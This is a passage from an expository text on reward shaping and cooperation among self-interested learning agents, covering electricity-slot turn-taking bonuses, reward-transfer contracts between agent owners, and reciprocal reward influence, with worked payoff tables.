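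These experiments used one small model, Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, and agents could choose between only two moves. They do not show how larger models, or agents that can talk to each other, would behave.

### A bonus for sharing electricity slots

Perera and colleagues applied a conditional bonus to households that want to use the same time slot. They compared three strategies: always use the preferred slot, start in it and then copy the other household, or start outside it and then copy. The bonus applies only when one household starts in the preferred slot and the other starts outside it, so that they take turns.

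They simulated this with replicator dynamics, which a potential cannot affect. Each of 1,000 simulations started from a random mix of strategies, with the extra cost of moving, p, set to 0.5. Without the bonus, most simulations at a discount factor of 0.51 ended with both households always using the preferred slot, and more ended in turn-taking at 0.95. With the bonus, the simulations ended in turn-taking at both discount factors.

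Taking turns costs the two households an average of (1 + p)/2 = 0.75 a round, compared with 1 for always sharing the slot. This difference accounts for the reported saving of about 25%.

The bonus was very large, worth 49 at a discount factor of 0.51 on a scale where sharing the slot carries a penalty of 1. The simulations therefore show that a large enough reward moves the basins of attraction, but they don't show how small the reward could be and still have that effect.

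Perera and colleagues say that the bonus leaves the game's pure-strategy equilibria unchanged. This is true when the discount factor is above p. When it is below p, taking turns is not an equilibrium of the original game, so a bonus that makes households take turns has created a new equilibrium. Perera and colleagues also report turn-taking at very low discount factors. With p at 0.5, the bonus has created a new equilibrium wherever they report turn-taking at a discount factor below 0.5.

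They also tested a version of the bonus on reinforcement learners in the full simulation. An agent received the bonus after giving up some of its own savings to lower the others' costs, but only if both its own costs and the others' were below their recent averages. It could check this from total demand and prices, without knowing the other households' preferences.

Two agents that each had one appliance learned to take turns, and their costs fell noticeably. In a case with four appliances and two equilibria, agents found the better equilibrium more often with the bonus, but Perera and colleagues do not say how often, or how many runs they averaged. They also weighted the bonus at 0.99 and the agent's own costs at 0.01, so the agents were learning mostly to earn the bonus.

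### Who would adopt such terms?

So far the designer could choose the rewards of every agent that needed changing. In practice, agents may belong to different owners, and each owner decides what its own agent should maximise. Suppose two owners are about to send memoryless agents into the running example. Each can choose a selfish reward, so that its agent defects, or a prosocial one with a weight above 1/3, so that its agent always cooperates. The owners care only about the points their agents earn in the game:

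| Own choice | Other owner chooses prosocial | Other owner chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 3 | 0 |
| Selfish | 4 | 1 |

This is the original prisoner's dilemma, because each owner does better with a selfish agent, whatever the other owner does. Willis and colleagues object more generally that self-interested owners may have no reason to adopt added rewards.

Willis and colleagues instead propose a contract to transfer part of the agents' actual rewards. If the contract applies only when both owners sign, signing is safe because an owner who signs gets 3 points if the other also signs and 1 point if not, the same as without a contract. Someone still has to enforce the transfers, and Willis and colleagues leave open how.

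An owner can gain even when it is the only one to make a binding promise. Suppose one owner promises to transfer 40% of its agent's reward to the other. If the first agent defects, the other agent earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 by cooperating and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 by defecting, so it cooperates. The first agent still does better by defecting, and keeps 2.4 of its 4 points. Both owners get more than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection, but their total is 4, compared with 6 from mutual cooperation.

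In the electricity study, Perera and colleagues examined what happens when only some households adopt the bonus. Adopters and non-adopters both had lower costs than when nobody adopted. But at low discount factors, non-adopters gained more because adopters were more likely to start away from the preferred time.

The costs of taking turns show how uneven this can be. The table assumes that a lone adopter always starts away, and that two adopters are equally likely to take either role:

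| Discount factor | Neither adopts | Lone adopter | Its non-adopting partner | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

At a discount factor of 0.51, the non-adopter gets nearly all of the benefit. In both rows, a household should adopt if the other does not and stay out if the other does. This makes adoption a game of chicken, in which each household has a reason to wait for the other. It is still better than the owners' prisoner's dilemma, in which adopting alone always loses.

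The advantage of adopting alone disappears when the discount factor falls below p. At a discount factor of 0.3, a household that took turns and started away from the preferred slot would have a cost of 1.15, which is higher than its cost when both always use that slot. Whether adopters lose out therefore depends on how much households value later rounds.

An agent's owner takes less risk when the agent's added reward depends on how its partner behaves. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, point out that agents with unconditionally prosocial rewards cannot restrain a partner that exploits them. Their method instead rewards an agent for returning both help and harm. The agent keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped it, minus how much it has helped its partner. Its added reward is this balance multiplied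 by the effect of its current move on the partner.

Suppose both agents in the running example cooperate half of the time. Counting only immediate effects, cooperating gives the other agent 1.5 points more than it could expect, and defecting gives it 1.5 points less. If the partner defects while the agent cooperates, the balance falls by 3. In the next round, the agent gets an added reward of (−3) × (−1.5) = 4.5 for defecting and −4.5 for cooperating. If the partner instead cooperates while the agent defects, the signs of these rewards are reversed. Zhou and colleagues report that such agents can lead purely selfish learners to cooperate and can resist exploitation.

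A bonus for mutual cooperation gives similar protection, even to agents without memory. With a bonus of 2, an agent's best move against a defector is still to defect. If only one owner adopts the bonus, both agents should end up defecting and earning 1 point each, so the adopter loses only the points its agent gives up while learning. If both owners adopt it, the agents face a stag hunt, and a potential can help them reach the cooperative equilibrium. The protection ends if an owner stops its agent from learning once it cooperates, because the other owner could then replace its own agent with a defector.

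A potential-based term on its own also lets the agent learn a best response to whatever its partner does. The owner's agent gives up some reward early on by offering to cooperate, but it is not committed to cooperating with a partner that never responds. In the 2008 experiment, shaping one agent helped mainly the poorer runs, so an owner who wants to avoid bad outcomes could have a selfish reason to adopt such a term, provided that the game already has a cooperative equilibrium.
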